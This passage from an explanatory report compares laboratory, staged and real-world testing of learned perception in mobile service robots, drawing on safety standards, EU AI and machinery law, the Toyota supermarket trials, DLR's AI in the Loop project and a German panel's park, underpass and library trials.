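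Household robots now have their own standard for comparing performance. iTeh Standards' *New Standard Sets Performance Testing for Household Robots* (2026) reports that the new edition, EN IEC 62849:2026, adds stronger tests of obstacle avoidance for robots up to 1.75 m tall. The standard specifies how to measure performance but sets no minimum, so a buyer can use the results to tell which of two robots avoids obstacles better, but not whether either is good enough.

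### What the standards supply

Safety standards provide test objects, requirements for particular kinds of machine, and a scale of reliability. IEC 61496-3 covers laser scanners and similar devices that protect people by emitting light and detecting its reflection. The 2018 edition, which Memmesheimer and colleagues consulted, defines cylinders and cones that represent whole bodies, lower legs or other body parts. Testers cover them in three materials: black, which reflects 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers; white, which reflects 80% to 90%; and retro-reflective, which sends light straight back to the scanner. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, describes two cylinders that reflect 2% to 6% of the light and represent a standing and a lying person.

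IEC (2025), which replaced the 2018 edition, requires the supplier to state the smallest object the device can detect, between 30 and 200 mm. The device must respond to the test piece anywhere in its detection zone, whether the piece is still or moving. The standard also includes tests with interfering light, reflective backgrounds and deliberate faults. For the less demanding of its two device types, a single fault that weakens detection must lock the device no later than the next periodic test. A tester can create such faults in a laboratory, but a robot in a station might run for years before one occurs.

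ISO 13482 is the nearest thing to a general safety standard for robots in public places. ISO (2014) wrote the current edition for personal care robots, in particular mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people, and confirmed it in 2020. A revision will extend the title and scope to service robots in personal and commercial use. BSI, the British standards body, says the revision is needed because the market has grown since 2014 to include many types of robot with their own hazards. The revision reached the final-draft stage on 24 July 2025, according to the catalogue entry *ISO/FDIS 13482* from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition remained in force. IEC 63327, which covers commercial floor-cleaning robots, does mention that they work among large crowds.

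ISO 13849-1 defines the performance levels, from a to e. Level d permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers establish the level mainly by calculation, from the reliability of the components, how they back each other up and the share of faults the system detects. A day of practical trials cannot confirm such a rate, but it can expose a function that does not work at all. The European Union adopted the 2023 edition as a harmonised standard in 2024, according to Ireland's standards authority (NSAI, 2025). The authorities presume that a machine that complies with a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

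### European law from January 2027

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and adds requirements on AI and on protection against digital tampering. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) set out who must assess the products that the regulation lists as high-risk. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, must assess those in Part A of Annex I, which include self-evolving safety components. Manufacturers can declare conformity themselves for products in Part B if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Certificates issued before the change remain valid until they expire, but a product to which the new AI or cyber-safety requirements apply may need a supplementary one.

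The term "self-evolving" clearly fits a network that keeps learning after sale, but less clearly one whose parameters the manufacturer freezes beforehand, as in most of the systems described so far. The Commission's guide to the regulation, still in preparation in April 2026, will include a part on AI but will not be binding.

The standards also lag behind the law. At the April meeting, the Commission had nearly finished checking about 670 existing standards against the new requirements, and it expected to restrict some of them where they do not cover AI safety. In September, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, on safe distances between people and machinery, to the list of harmonised standards, but that list belongs to the old directive and expires with it. A manufacturer whose robot relies on a learned detector for protection may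 therefore have to convince a notified body before there is a harmonised standard for testing one.

### Where industrial test pieces fall short

Most of these standards originated in workplaces. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that the standards assume healthy adults who have been briefed on the risks, and consider harm to only one person at a time. In a park or station, a robot meets children and frail people who do not know the danger and cannot avoid it. An ISO working draft on requirements common to industrial and service robots makes the same distinction, defining an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access.

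The sizes of the German test pieces show the limits of this assumption. The standing child is 45 mm wide at the floor and 61 mm wide at a height of 100 mm. A scanner at that height with a stated minimum object size of 70 mm could pass its test with a 70 mm cylinder, but this would not guarantee that it detects the child's legs. The hiking pole and grill leg, at 20 and 11 mm, are thinner than any object size that IEC 61496-3 covers. The standard also sets no requirements for outdoor use.

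Changing the dimensions would correct these omissions for a laser scanner, because its detection follows simple physics. More beams hit a wider object, and a lighter-coloured one reflects more light. A scanner that detects a thin, dark cylinder should therefore also detect a thicker or lighter-coloured leg at the same distance, so a test with one hard case can cover many easier ones. In IEC's example, at least one complete beam will hit the cylinder if neighbouring beams are no further apart than half its diameter. For a 70 mm cylinder at 5 metres, the beams may be up to 35 mm apart, an angle of 0.4 degrees. At that angle, a complete beam is certain to hit the 11 mm grill leg only within about 80 cm. Even then, the chrome may reflect the light elsewhere, and IEC warns that scanners can miss mirror-like objects.

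Test cases for a trained camera model have no comparable order from hard to easy. The fire-protection suit that confused Kurzidem and colleagues' detector makes a worker bulkier, and so easier for a laser scanner to detect. A cylinder in dark cloth cannot represent such a case. A person detector may well correctly ignore a denim cylinder and still recognise every child in the park. It may also report the cylinder as a person for reasons that do not apply to a child in a raincoat.

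The test can still be informative about obstacle detection, where the robot has to avoid anything solid, whatever its label. The park robot's camera supplies both colour and depth, and depth readings could reveal a cylinder that the network does not recognise. Memmesheimer and colleagues do not report whether colour or depth led the robot to stop, so its successes with the child-sized pieces are weak evidence of how well it recognises children. IEC 61496-3 itself does not cover complex classification of objects, or devices that rely on light they did not emit, such as ordinary colour cameras. ISO 16001 for earth-moving machinery does include test pieces for cameras, but it was not written for robots among the public.

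### Designing test pieces from the operational design domain

Supporters of laboratory testing can reply that these are faults of particular test pieces, which engineers can replace. The German panel replaced its pieces for the park with some made from pipes and cloth. Engineers can list the people and things in the operational design domain, work out which of their properties make them hard for the sensor to detect, and build pieces with those properties. For a laser scanner, the properties are mainly width and reflectance. For a trained detector, they include posture, clothing, lighting and how much of the body is visible, so the piece has to be a clothed, adjustable figure or a real volunteer in front of a stationary robot.

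The test conditions need to be standardised as much as the object. ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure* (2025), a companion to the stopping test, records the distance, angle, lighting and occlusion for each trial and whether the target was a human or an obstacle. It reports detection rates for each scenario as well as overall, so a good average does not hide poor results in low light, which the procedure gives as an example of what testers should note.

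Five distances, four angles, three light levels and three degrees of occlusion give 180 trials per figure. At two minutes per trial, one figure takes six hours and ten figures take 60 hours. A team could repeat these trials for every major version of the software, which would hardly be possible in a public place with volunteers of every kind. But adding three walking speeds would triple the time, so the testers have to choose the combinations that matter, and they can leave out one in which the robot's perception fails.

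Testers also need evidence that a figure is a fair substitute for a person. They can film the figure and a volunteer of the same size in the same clothes and positions, and compare how often the detector finds each. If it finds the figure more often, the test is too lenient, and the result of this comparison may change with the next version of the network. If the set of figures is published, developers can add pictures of them to the training data and improve the score without improving the detection of people. Testers can prevent this by changing the clothes or keeping some figures secret, but then two laboratories no longer run quite the same test.

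The choice of test pieces also depends on what the panel thinks to include. The Stuttgart tests included a grill leg because someone had thought of barbecues. Memmesheimer and colleagues report that it became clear in the outdoor trials that both they and the teams deploying the robots struggled to test safety beyond stairs and obstacle detection.

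## The case for testing in real surroundings

A panel can only build test pieces for hazards it has thought of. Engineers who prefer to test in real surroundings argue that a building in daily use exposes a robot to situations nobody would have listed. They also point out that developers keep changing learned software after delivery, so testing has to continue where the robot works.

### AI in the Loop

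Three German organisations built a project around this view. AI in the Loop ran from January 2022 to December 2024 with funding from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, according to *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Alexander Lampe*, the project manager's web page at Mittweida University of Applied Sciences. DLR's *AI in the Loop project* describes each partner's role. DLR's Institute for AI Safety and Security coordinated the work and provided a training laboratory in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, with self-driving telepresence robots, which usually carry a screen for video calls. Mittweida developed the driving functions. IAV, an engineering company that works mainly for carmakers, supplied the platform that connected and controlled the robots.

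When the project started, Lampe explained in IAV's *Better together* (2022) that developers had until then trained AI on recorded data in a separate, artificial environment. DLR's *AI in the Loop* objects that recorded data have limits for software that controls physical machines, and that developers still have to test the result in a real environment afterwards. One reason is that a recording cannot react to the retrained model's decisions.

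The partners therefore moved the whole training loop into the place where the robots drove. One cycle went roughly as follows.

1. The robots drive around the institute, and their software records what happens.
2. Developers adapt or retrain the model, using cloud services.
3. They pack the new version into a container, a bundle that includes everything the model needs to run, and send it to the robots through IAV's platform.
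4. They monitor whether the software runs properly and watch how the robots now behave.
5. They evaluate the model's reliability and then verify its safety against the parameters of the operational design domain.

Software companies call such a cycle DevOps, short for development and operations. DLR notes that large online services already work this way, but on their own servers, where a bad update cannot cause a collision.

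Frank Köster, the institute's founding director, told IAV that it was strategically important to set up the laboratory "as close to the real world as possible". At the time of the interview, the robots were already collecting guests from the lift, driving through a crowd and having their first interactions with people, but they could not yet recognise frequent visitors. Köster said that service robots served mainly to make the institute's work visible and were not its main topic. The intended product was the tool chain, which DLR wanted to use later in robotics, aviation and cars.

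DLR's *AI-in-the-loop* now describes the result as faster and more efficient than offline methods, but gives no figures. The institute's publication list, DLR's *Einträge mit Themengebiet "Institut für KI-Sicherheit"*, had 204 entries in April 2026, and none of the titles mentions measurements from the project's robots. The closest are a 2024 student thesis on demonstration scenarios for a robot platform and a 2025 paper on a common data model for robots. Lampe's page lists a 2024 comparison of ways to scale machine-learning software in containers, which concerns the computing infrastructure. AI in the Loop therefore provides a detailed design for testing in real surroundings, but no evidence that the design finds more faults than a laboratory would.

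### Six test weeks in a supermarket

*Demonstrating Mobile Manipulation in the Wild* (Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues, 2024) reports Toyota Research Institute's measurements of a two-armed, wheeled robot shopping in a real supermarket. For each run, a computer drew a random list of 20 products from about 1,000, sometimes with two of the same product. The robot had to find them on the shelves, put them in a basket and return to its starting point. Each run lasted up to half an hour.

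The robot's perception had several learned parts. One network turned pairs of camera images into distances, another drew boxes around the products on a shelf, and a third traced each product's outline. A classifier then compared the picture with a database of product photographs from the internet, and could also decide that the product was not in the database. The engineers had moved cameras through the shop beforehand to map the position of every product.

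The engineers returned to the shop every three months for 18 months. Each of the six tests ran for four hours a night on five consecutive nights, and the engineers changed neither hardware nor software during the week. They replaced the first robot with a new model after the third test.

| Measure | Earlier test | Sixth test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 21.4% (third test, first robot) | 35.7% |
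| Products on the list that the robot retrieved | 8.9% (fifth test) | 28.9% |
| Different products the robot tried to pick | 164 (fifth test) | 389 |
| Time per product | About 6 minutes (first test) | Under 2 minutes |

A run counted as completed if the robot visited all 20 positions, tried to pick the products and drove back, even if it picked nothing up. It counted as a failure if the robot had a fault it could not recover from or an operator made an emergency stop. The difference between 21.4% and 35.7% therefore measures how reliably the whole machine kept running, including the effect of a new robot, and reveals little about perception. The samples were also modest. The 389 products in the last test require at least 20 lists, but Bajracharya and colleagues do not give the number of runs. If there were a few dozen, chance alone could shift the rate by several points.

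### Chains of actions

Bajracharya and colleagues explain the low completion rates with simple arithmetic. If a run consists of *n* actions, such as planning a path, driving to a shelf or closing a gripper, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole run succeeds with probability

*P* = *p*ⁿ.

If each action succeeds with probability *p* = 0.99, the probability *P* of completing *n* actions without a failure falls below 35.7% at *n* = 103. At ten actions a minute, the robot performs 600 actions in an hour and has only a 0.2% chance of completing them all without a failure.

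The formula can also be used to calculate reliability per action from the completion rate. At the same pace, a 30-minute run has 300 actions, so a completion rate of 35.7% corresponds to a reliability of about 99.66% per action. To complete 90% of the runs, the robot would need about 99.965%, or one failure in roughly 2,850 actions. Researchers who see one failure in 100 laboratory tests of a component could easily and wrongly conclude that it is ready for use.

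The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that each one ends the run. Robots can sometimes try again, which is why the engineers put so much weight on recovery from faults. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) provides data for checking the formula. It reports on a newer robot that stocks supermarket shelves, which handled more than 98% of 724 objects correctly and completed more than 87% of 70 tasks. With an average of 10.3 objects per task, a success rate of 98.7% per object would give 87% per task, so the formula fits well here. In eight of the nine unsuccessful tasks, the robot still did part of the job. All the picking failures came from the classifier, and several sometimes occurred within one task, perhaps because of a slow network connection, so they were not fully independent.

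This arithmetic is a reason to test whole tasks, which engineers can also do in a laboratory. Given enough hours, a complete robot in a mock shop would also have exposed the two faults that Bajracharya and colleagues describe in most detail. In the first, the software that maps obstacles was supposed to ignore the robot's own arms, but small errors in the calculated arm position occasionally made it treat part of an arm as an obstacle, and the robot could then find no path. In the second, the robot drove sideways to reach a distant product and turned its head to keep the product in view, which skewed the images and made the recognition software fail much more often. Engineers had tested the parts separately and found nothing wrong.

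### Overfitting to a laboratory

The stronger argument is that engineers who use the same laboratory every day may tune a robot to that laboratory's peculiarities. A similar problem occurs in machine learning, where developers train a model on a training set, adjust its settings using a validation set, and keep a test set for the final evaluation. Each time they choose a setting because it scores well on the validation set, they may be choosing one that suits the peculiarities of that set. This overfitting makes the validation score too optimistic.

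Bajracharya and colleagues compare a laboratory to a validation set and the field to a test set. Their robot scored significantly better in their mock shop than in a real supermarket, partly because real customers leave products in odd positions and staff keep rearranging the shelves. But they attribute a large part of the difference to their constant access to the mock shop, which let them tune the robot to it without noticing.

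A small example shows how strong the effect can be even if the laboratory is a perfect copy. Suppose engineers try ten settings that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 50%. They run each setting 20 times in the mock shop and keep the best. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 11 percentage points,

and the best of ten such scores lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The engineers would therefore report a success rate of about 67%, and the robot would achieve 50% in the real shop. Nothing about the real shop would have to be harder.

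Bajracharya and colleagues publish no scores from the mock shop, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap came from tuning rather than from the difficulty of the real shop. Engineers could separate the two causes by also testing in a second mock shop never used for development. A drop in scores from the first mock shop to the second would come from overfitting, and a further drop in the real shop would come from features the mock shops lacked.

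The comparison also shows a weakness in the Toyota trials. The engineers analysed the failures of every field test, used the results to decide what to improve, and then went back to the same supermarket. A machine-learning developer who did this with a test set would have turned it into another validation set. The six visits were three months apart, which reduces the problem, but the last result is still weaker evidence about supermarkets in general than a first visit to an unfamiliar one would have been. AI in the Loop has this problem more severely, because its models were to learn in the building where the partners tested them.

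A better replica does not remove the need to test in real surroundings. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that restocks crisps. The researchers trained it in a copy of a supermarket aisle with a real shelf, trolley and product boxes, then measured its success over 50 attempts per condition. Each attempt used the same robot pose, with slight changes in the robot's position relative to the shelf. The description suggests that these attempts took place in the same copy. If so, a good score shows mainly that the robot had learned to restock that particular shelf.

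Recent tests suggest that performance can drop sharply in unfamiliar places. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares models that control humanoid robots as they walk and handle objects. XR-1, the best model on unfamiliar tasks, succeeded in 80.2% of trials on tasks from its training and in 25.2% on new ones. When the scene was also new, no model averaged more than 15.5% success. In *RoboBenchMart* (2025), which covers shops, the most robust model, π0.5, failed in more than 90% of attempts when both the shop and the products were unfamiliar, even though the researchers had adapted it to shop work.

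Both studies appear to have run their trials in simulation, so they measure the effect of unfamiliar scenes fairly cleanly, since nothing physical changed between the familiar and the new ones. But they cover grasping and moving objects, where one misjudged distance can ruin an attempt. A person detector trained on millions of varied images would probably lose much less performance in a new building. The results also weaken the case for testing outside the laboratory. If a simulated shop can reveal a fall from 80% to 25%, this fault depends on the scene being new to the robot, and a laboratory that changes its scenes often enough could find it too.

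### What the field trials left out

The tests took place in a real supermarket but were staged in several respects. The engineers worked at night, when the shop was closed, so the robot met no customers and no sunlight. Bajracharya and colleagues cite liability and safety as the reasons, and this was a reasonable precaution with a robot that failed in nearly two runs out of three. The engineers also removed fresh produce, refrigerated goods, glass and anything heavier than 4.5 kg from the list, mainly to avoid damaging the products or the robot. They installed their own Wi-Fi network for the week, and an operator stood by with a remote emergency stop.

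The robots in Sankt Augustin did meet people, but in an office building where the staff worked on AI safety and visitors came by appointment or invitation. On the five dimensions of closeness to reality, the two projects departed from ordinary use in different ways.

| Dimension | Toyota's supermarket | DLR's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | The robot's cameras, real shelves | The robots' cameras, real corridors |
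| Motion | Real | Real |
| Place | A working shop, mapped in advance | The building where the models were trained |
| People | None but the test team | Staff and guests |
| Duration | 20 hours per test | Three-year project, no published operating hours |

The Toyota trials therefore provide no evidence about detecting people, the most important perception task for most mobile service robots. They do show how well the robot recognised products among the disorder that customers had left during the day. A laboratory would struggle to copy this disorder, because the people who arrange a mock shelf know what the robot finds difficult.

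Real surroundings are also a poor source of rare events. Köster wanted the robots to understand that a chair had fallen over, or that a person lying on the floor might be ill, and mentioned that a special pattern on a T-shirt can stop a network from recognising an object correctly. People rarely collapse in the corridor of a research institute or wear such a T-shirt by chance, so the researchers would have to stage these events with volunteers. That would be a laboratory test in a real corridor. It would keep the real floor and light, which may well be worth having, but the place would no longer supply the cases by itself.

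The public was present at the German evaluators' trials in the park, library and underpass, which removed the largest of these simplifications but gave the evaluators less control.

### Whether people behave as they would outside

There is some evidence that people do not treat a robot differently in a laboratory, which would remove one clear advantage of field testing. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Virtual reality check* (2023) describes an experiment by the company HFC Human Factors Consult with a mobile museum robot. Some participants walked through a real exhibition with it, others through a virtual reality copy, and others through a game-like version on a screen. The researchers recorded how people moved and asked about their experience. They found no significant differences in trust in the robot or engagement with it, and concluded that the cheaper formats are usable for such research.

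This result is weaker than it looks. The experiment may have found no significant difference because it was too small to detect one, and Fraunhofer FOKUS does not give the number of participants in its summary. More importantly, everyone in the real exhibition had agreed to take part in a study, so the experiment compares volunteers in a real room with volunteers in a simulated one. A commuter who comes across a cleaning robot on the way to a train has not volunteered and may not want to look at it.

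People in real places also change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. *From Metrics to Meaning* (2026) describes a field experiment with Sota, a small robot placed at a shop entrance to attract customers. The researchers warn that some people may have stopped because the robot was new to them. They say this could become rarer over time, while the staff would get better at taking over the conversation. They recommend longer trials that follow both groups.

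These differences matter for a test of perception because they change the images the robot records. People who stop out of curiosity stand upright, close to the robot and facing its camera, and are easy to detect. Those who have seen the robot every day for a year walk past it while looking at a phone, or step in front of it with a suitcase. A detector could therefore miss more people in its second year than in its first week, even if the software and building stay the same. Neither a laboratory test with volunteers nor a one-week field test would show this. Köster was interested in a related question, whether people push a robot aside or make room for it, and an institute with the same staff for three years would have been a good place to study it.

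### Evidence after a model update

Retraining a system makes earlier test results out of date. The Toyota engineers avoided this during each test by freezing the software for a week, so all 20 hours apply to one system. Once they started on the next version, the results applied only to the old one.

AI in the Loop could not freeze its models, because the project was about changing them during operation. Köster told IAV that safety proofs for a system under repeated development required new methods. DLR addresses this in the last step of the cycle, where the researchers evaluate the reliability of the current model rather than try to preserve the evidence for an old one. They then verify the current model's safety against the operational design domain, which stays the same while the model changes. If the domain includes backlit corridors and people walking at 1.6 metres per second, every new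 version has to handle both before the verification is complete.

This gives updates a fixed standard, but a building in normal use may not supply the conditions needed to apply it. After a week of cloudy weather, developers don't know how well the latest version works in low sun. They can replay recordings from sunny days and check whether the new version still finds everyone the old one found. This quickly tests for newly introduced errors, although it uses the recorded data that the developers wanted to rely on less. They can also stage the missing conditions with a lamp and a few colleagues.

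Frequent updates also leave little time for rare faults to appear. If a robot drives 40 hours a week and receives a new model every week, no version accumulates more than 40 hours, even if the project has recorded thousands. The team can use those records to estimate how often its process produces a bad model, but it can measure the current model's rate of dangerous failures only from that model's own hours. To get enough hours, it has to update less often or run more robots with the same version.

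DLR is not the only organisation with this difficulty. Between October 2020 and September 2022, Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute for safe software, and the robot maker Magazino looked for faster ways to update fleets of mobile robots. Fraunhofer IKS's *RoboDevOps* explains that robots depend on many more factors than ordinary software does.

The European Union's AI Act takes a partly similar approach to products already on sale. Under the amended text, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. A manufacturer can therefore describe in advance how it will retrain a model and what tests each version must pass. Such a plan can settle the legal status of an update, but its tests must still be good enough to detect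 a model that has got worse.

### Permission for public trials

European law treats trials among the public differently from laboratory tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A separate exemption covers systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The Act may therefore cover a manufacturer's prototype but not a university's experimental robot tested in the same corridor. Data protection and product safety laws apply to both.

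The Act has a special procedure for real-world trials of high-risk systems. The procedure used to cover only the uses listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended it to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Learned perception in such a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires assessment by an outside body. The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety function. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, not only to add convenience or efficiency. The network that switches off the Kelo AD's ultraviolet lamps has that safety purpose. The park robot's camera is a less obvious case because the robot also has a bumper.

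To run a trial under this procedure, the provider has to send the market surveillance authority of the country concerned a plan that states the aims, methods, place, period, population and monitoring. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the trial counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The provider also has to register the trial under a unique EU-wide number, and any ethical review that other laws require is still necessary. A team that intends to retrain its model during the trial would be wise to say so in the plan, because otherwise the authority approves a trial of a system that the first update will change.

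This route is open to products under the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I. For products under Section B, each member state decides whether to allow real-world trials at all. A state that allows them must set up its own framework, with a high level of protection for health and safety, and notify the Commission before applying it. Most service robots count as machinery, so their route to real-world testing depends on which section covers machinery. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, reported in May 2026, before the law was final, that machinery would move from Section A to Section B, but it had only one source for this. Under Section B, a manufacturer could need a new kind of permission in every country where it wants to test, and some countries might offer none.

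Manufacturers can also use a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system for a limited time. Every member state must have access to a working sandbox by 2 August 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). A sandbox can include trials in real surroundings if the authority and the manufacturer agree on safeguards. At the end, the authority writes a report that notified bodies must take into account in the manufacturer's favour, so a field trial can speed up certification. The authority can suspend the trial if it finds a significant risk that cannot be reduced. Manufacturers who follow the agreed plan in good faith face no administrative fines, but they remain liable for any harm to passers-by.

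## The case for moving from laboratory to public space in stages

Before a manufacturer tests a robot among passers-by, it needs evidence, collected elsewhere, that the robot is safe enough to be there. Supporters of staged testing start from this need and argue that no single setting is both realistic enough and controlled enough. They conclude that a robot should pass through several settings, each closer to real use than the last and able to reveal faults that the previous one could not.

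Testing in stages saves money, because a fault that takes up a developer's afternoon in simulation may close a passage and waste a trip if it first appears in a railway station. It also helps to explain failures. If a person detector works in a laboratory but fails in a foyer with the same robot and the same volunteers, the cause is probably something about the foyer.

A small calculation shows what the stages have to achieve. Suppose a robot has 40 faults, and each of three settings reveals half of the faults that reach it. The number left is

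40 × 0.5³ = 5.

This only works if a fault missed in one setting still has an even chance of appearing in the next. If the testers use the same list of scenes every time, the 20 faults missed in simulation will probably be missed in the other two settings as well. Checking nine video frames of a kneeling worker has the same problem, because a system that misses the worker in one frame is more likely to miss the worker in the others. A new stage is worth adding only if it includes something the earlier ones lacked.

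### LNE's three platforms

The French test laboratory LNE has divided its robot testing this way. Its activity report for 2023 presents three platforms as a trade-off between realism and the number of situations a test can cover. LE.IA Simulation covers the most situations, and LE.IA Action uses the real robot among physical objects. LNE describes LE.IA Immersion, the bench with the 300-degree projection, as the best possible compromise.

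Everything on LE.IA Simulation is virtual. Testers can choose among several simulators, including Isaac Sim, CARLA and Gazebo, and adjust textures, lighting and shadows, according to agrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Simulation*. LNE says the platform can test several million variations of the surroundings. At two minutes each, a million physical trials would take nearly four years of nonstop testing. But the platform leaves out the robot's own computer, so a detector that is accurate but too slow for that computer could pass the tests.

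LE.IA Action has a climate chamber, tracking cameras, and modules with rough ground, mazes, door handles and valves, which follow designs from NIST, the American standards institute. LNE also tests how well a robot sees and moves in the dark. A climate chamber could expose physical faults that injected images leave out, such as a lens misting over when a robot comes in from the cold.

agrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Action* says the platform places a device in real-life situations, but also calls it a controlled reference environment. The second description fits better, since the sets are removable and the public is absent. The realism doesn't rise in every respect either. LNE can project walking people around a robot on the Immersion bench, while its description of Action mentions no people at all. A robot that moves from Immersion to Action gains solid objects and real ground but may lose its pedestrians.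 For a person detector, the last platform could therefore be the less realistic of the two. LNE also gives no example of a fault that one platform revealed after a robot had passed the one before.

### From a laboratory to a hospital ward

A hospital laboratory in Erlangen takes testing one step further, into a place with real patients. Fraunhofer IIS, a German institute for integrated circuits, runs the laboratory with the city's university hospital. The laboratory belongs to TEF-Health, a European network of test facilities for medical AI with 51 partners in nine countries. The Berlin Institute of Health at Charité coordinates the network, according to the science news service idw.

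Fraunhofer's *Robot Reality Check* offers controlled laboratory experiments and tests on the wards. The laboratory provides two robots, the humanoid Pepper and the wheeled temi, which can guide people and relay video calls. Customers can also bring their own robots. A trial can last a few days or several months, and the longer trials can cover long-term effects that a single visit would miss.

The laboratory also makes a customer's robot meet minimum safety requirements before the study begins, and a system that is not yet mature enough to be safe around people has to stay in the laboratory. Without such a rule, a robot would move to the next setting whatever happened in the last one.

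Fraunhofer IIS's *REGINA* describes a project that runs from October 2025 to March 2029 and uses the laboratory to test robots from seven other projects. One robot responds to spoken commands and helps with everyday hospital work, and another helps with sterilising surgical instruments. The project mainly studies speech, staff workload and ethics, so its results will probably show more about whether nurses find the robots useful than about how reliably the robots detect a patient with a walking frame.

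### A panel follows three robots

The German evaluation by Memmesheimer and colleagues, a three-phase project, took three robots from concept to public places. All three were at technology readiness level 6 or 7 on a nine-step scale of maturity, which roughly means they were prototypes that worked in realistic surroundings.

1. **Concept.** The team behind each robot proposed its own measures of success in four categories: task, interaction with people, safety and economic viability. The panel revised them at a workshop in Bonn in December 2023.
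2. **Controlled tests.** The panel spent a day with each robot: the library robot in a university room in Bottrop, the park robot on synthetic lawn in Stuttgart, and the sweeping robot in a closed-off part of the Ulm underpass.
3. **Public tests.** The panel spent another day with each robot, at the city library in Duisburg, on a lawn outside the Glyptothek museum in Munich, and in the Ulm underpass with pedestrians passing.

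The on-site tests took place in November 2024 and in May and June 2025. Fifteen people served on the panel, including roboticists, psychologists, safety experts and business economists. Between four and seven attended each event, and only one attended them all. The panel was not fully independent because it included representatives of the three projects that deployed the robots.

Letting each team propose its own measures followed the example of EuRoC, a European robotics competition with a freestyle stage. This approach makes sense for robots with such different jobs, but a team is unlikely to propose a measure on which its robot does badly.

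| Robot | Controlled phase | Public phase |
|---|---|---|
| Park robot | Two runs on synthetic lawn, 7 misses in each | 16 of 23 placed items on the lawn, 15 of 15 on gravel |
| Sweeping robot | 10 of 10 coffee spills and 9 of 10 pieces of paper | Paper and broken glass removed, coffee smeared |
| Library robot | 35.7% in one scored conversation | 43.18% in one scored conversation |

### Litter in Stuttgart and Munich

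The park robot's controlled runs do not give a success rate that can be compared with the one from Munich. For the first run in Stuttgart, Memmesheimer and colleagues list a total of 24 items (14 cigarette butts and 10 bottle caps) and 7 misses. The robot collected 17 of 24 items if the total includes the misses, and 24 of 31 if it doesn't. The second reading seems more likely, because the misses were mostly objects such as rubber bands and cable ties, which are neither butts nor caps. For Munich, the total clearly includes the misses, and all the items were butts or caps.

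The two Munich runs are easier to compare with each other. The robot missed seven of the 23 items on the lawn and none of the 15 on gravel. If the seven misses had fallen at random among the 38 items, all of them would have been on the lawn in only about 2% of cases. This figure probably understates the role of chance, because the robot can miss several pieces of litter in one detour. The difference is still probably real, but its cause is unclear because the surface, the size of the area and the presence of people all changed between the runs.

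Memmesheimer and colleagues attribute most of the misses on the lawn to the robot's avoidance of people, which led it past the litter near them. The robot had detected the people and correctly kept away, but it did not go back for the litter afterwards. Some bottle caps were also embedded in the grass, where the suction could not lift them. Neither problem is a perception error, so the score can fall between two stages even when the perception works well. Testers have to look at the individual failures to tell whether perception caused the fall.

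The Munich trial revealed a perception error that did not affect the score. Most of the 219 items the robot logged were litter that visitors had dropped, but some of the 206 it recorded as cigarette butts were rotten leaves. Stopping for a leaf wastes time but does not cause a miss, so a table of hits and misses does not include it.

In the concept phase, the panel had planned to record hits, misses and false positives, and to calculate both how much litter the robot found and how well it ignored other things. In Munich, it counted only hits and misses. Synthetic lawn on concrete has no rotten leaves, so the Stuttgart test was unlikely to reveal such false alarms. The Munich test revealed them only because somebody compared the robot's log with the panel's count.

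### Coffee in the underpass

The sweeping robot allows the clearest comparison of the three because both phases took place in the same underpass. In the closed-off part, it covered 67.6 square metres in five minutes, or 13.5 square metres per minute. In public, it covered an area of 7 by 18.5 metres in nine minutes, or about 14.4 square metres per minute, and avoided every obstacle. The panel's measure of efficiency depends only on area and time, so the robot's score improved in the public test even though it smeared the coffee.

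Pedestrians are an unlikely cause of the smearing. Memmesheimer and colleagues do not explain it, but larger spills, a worn brush or a full tank could have caused it. So could a change of machine, since they name only the Adlatus SR1300 in their methods but also list the CR700, from the same maker, in their discussion.

A robot that fails on a quarter of spills would still clean ten out of ten about 6% of the time. The spills in one run are also not independent, because the robot cleans them all with the same brush in the same condition, so the ten successes amount to little more than one observation. Five more runs in the closed-off area might have exposed the fault without any pedestrians present. The fault appeared in the public phase, but this is weak evidence that finding it required a public place.

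Both tests were also much smaller than planned. The concept called for an area of 20 by 60 metres (1,200 square metres) with three kinds of dirt. The public test covered about a ninth of that area.

### One conversation each

The library robot, a Pepper, recommends books. Its perception task is mostly to understand speech. The panel rated each item on a checklist from 0 to 5 and combined the categories into a score,

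*S* = 0.1*G* + 0.6*B* + 0.1*F* + 0.2*T*,

where *G* is the share of available points for the greeting, *B* for the book recommendation, *F* for the farewell and *T* for the technical functions. Both scores come from a single conversation. If the recommendation alone produced the gain of about 7.5 percentage points, its average rating rose by only about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale. A different observer or a different visitor could easily have caused that.

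The conversations also had different aims. In Bottrop, the robot failed partly because nobody could trigger its wish-list functions. In Duisburg, a visitor was looking for a particular book. The robot described the book but didn't say where it was in the library, and it never said goodbye.

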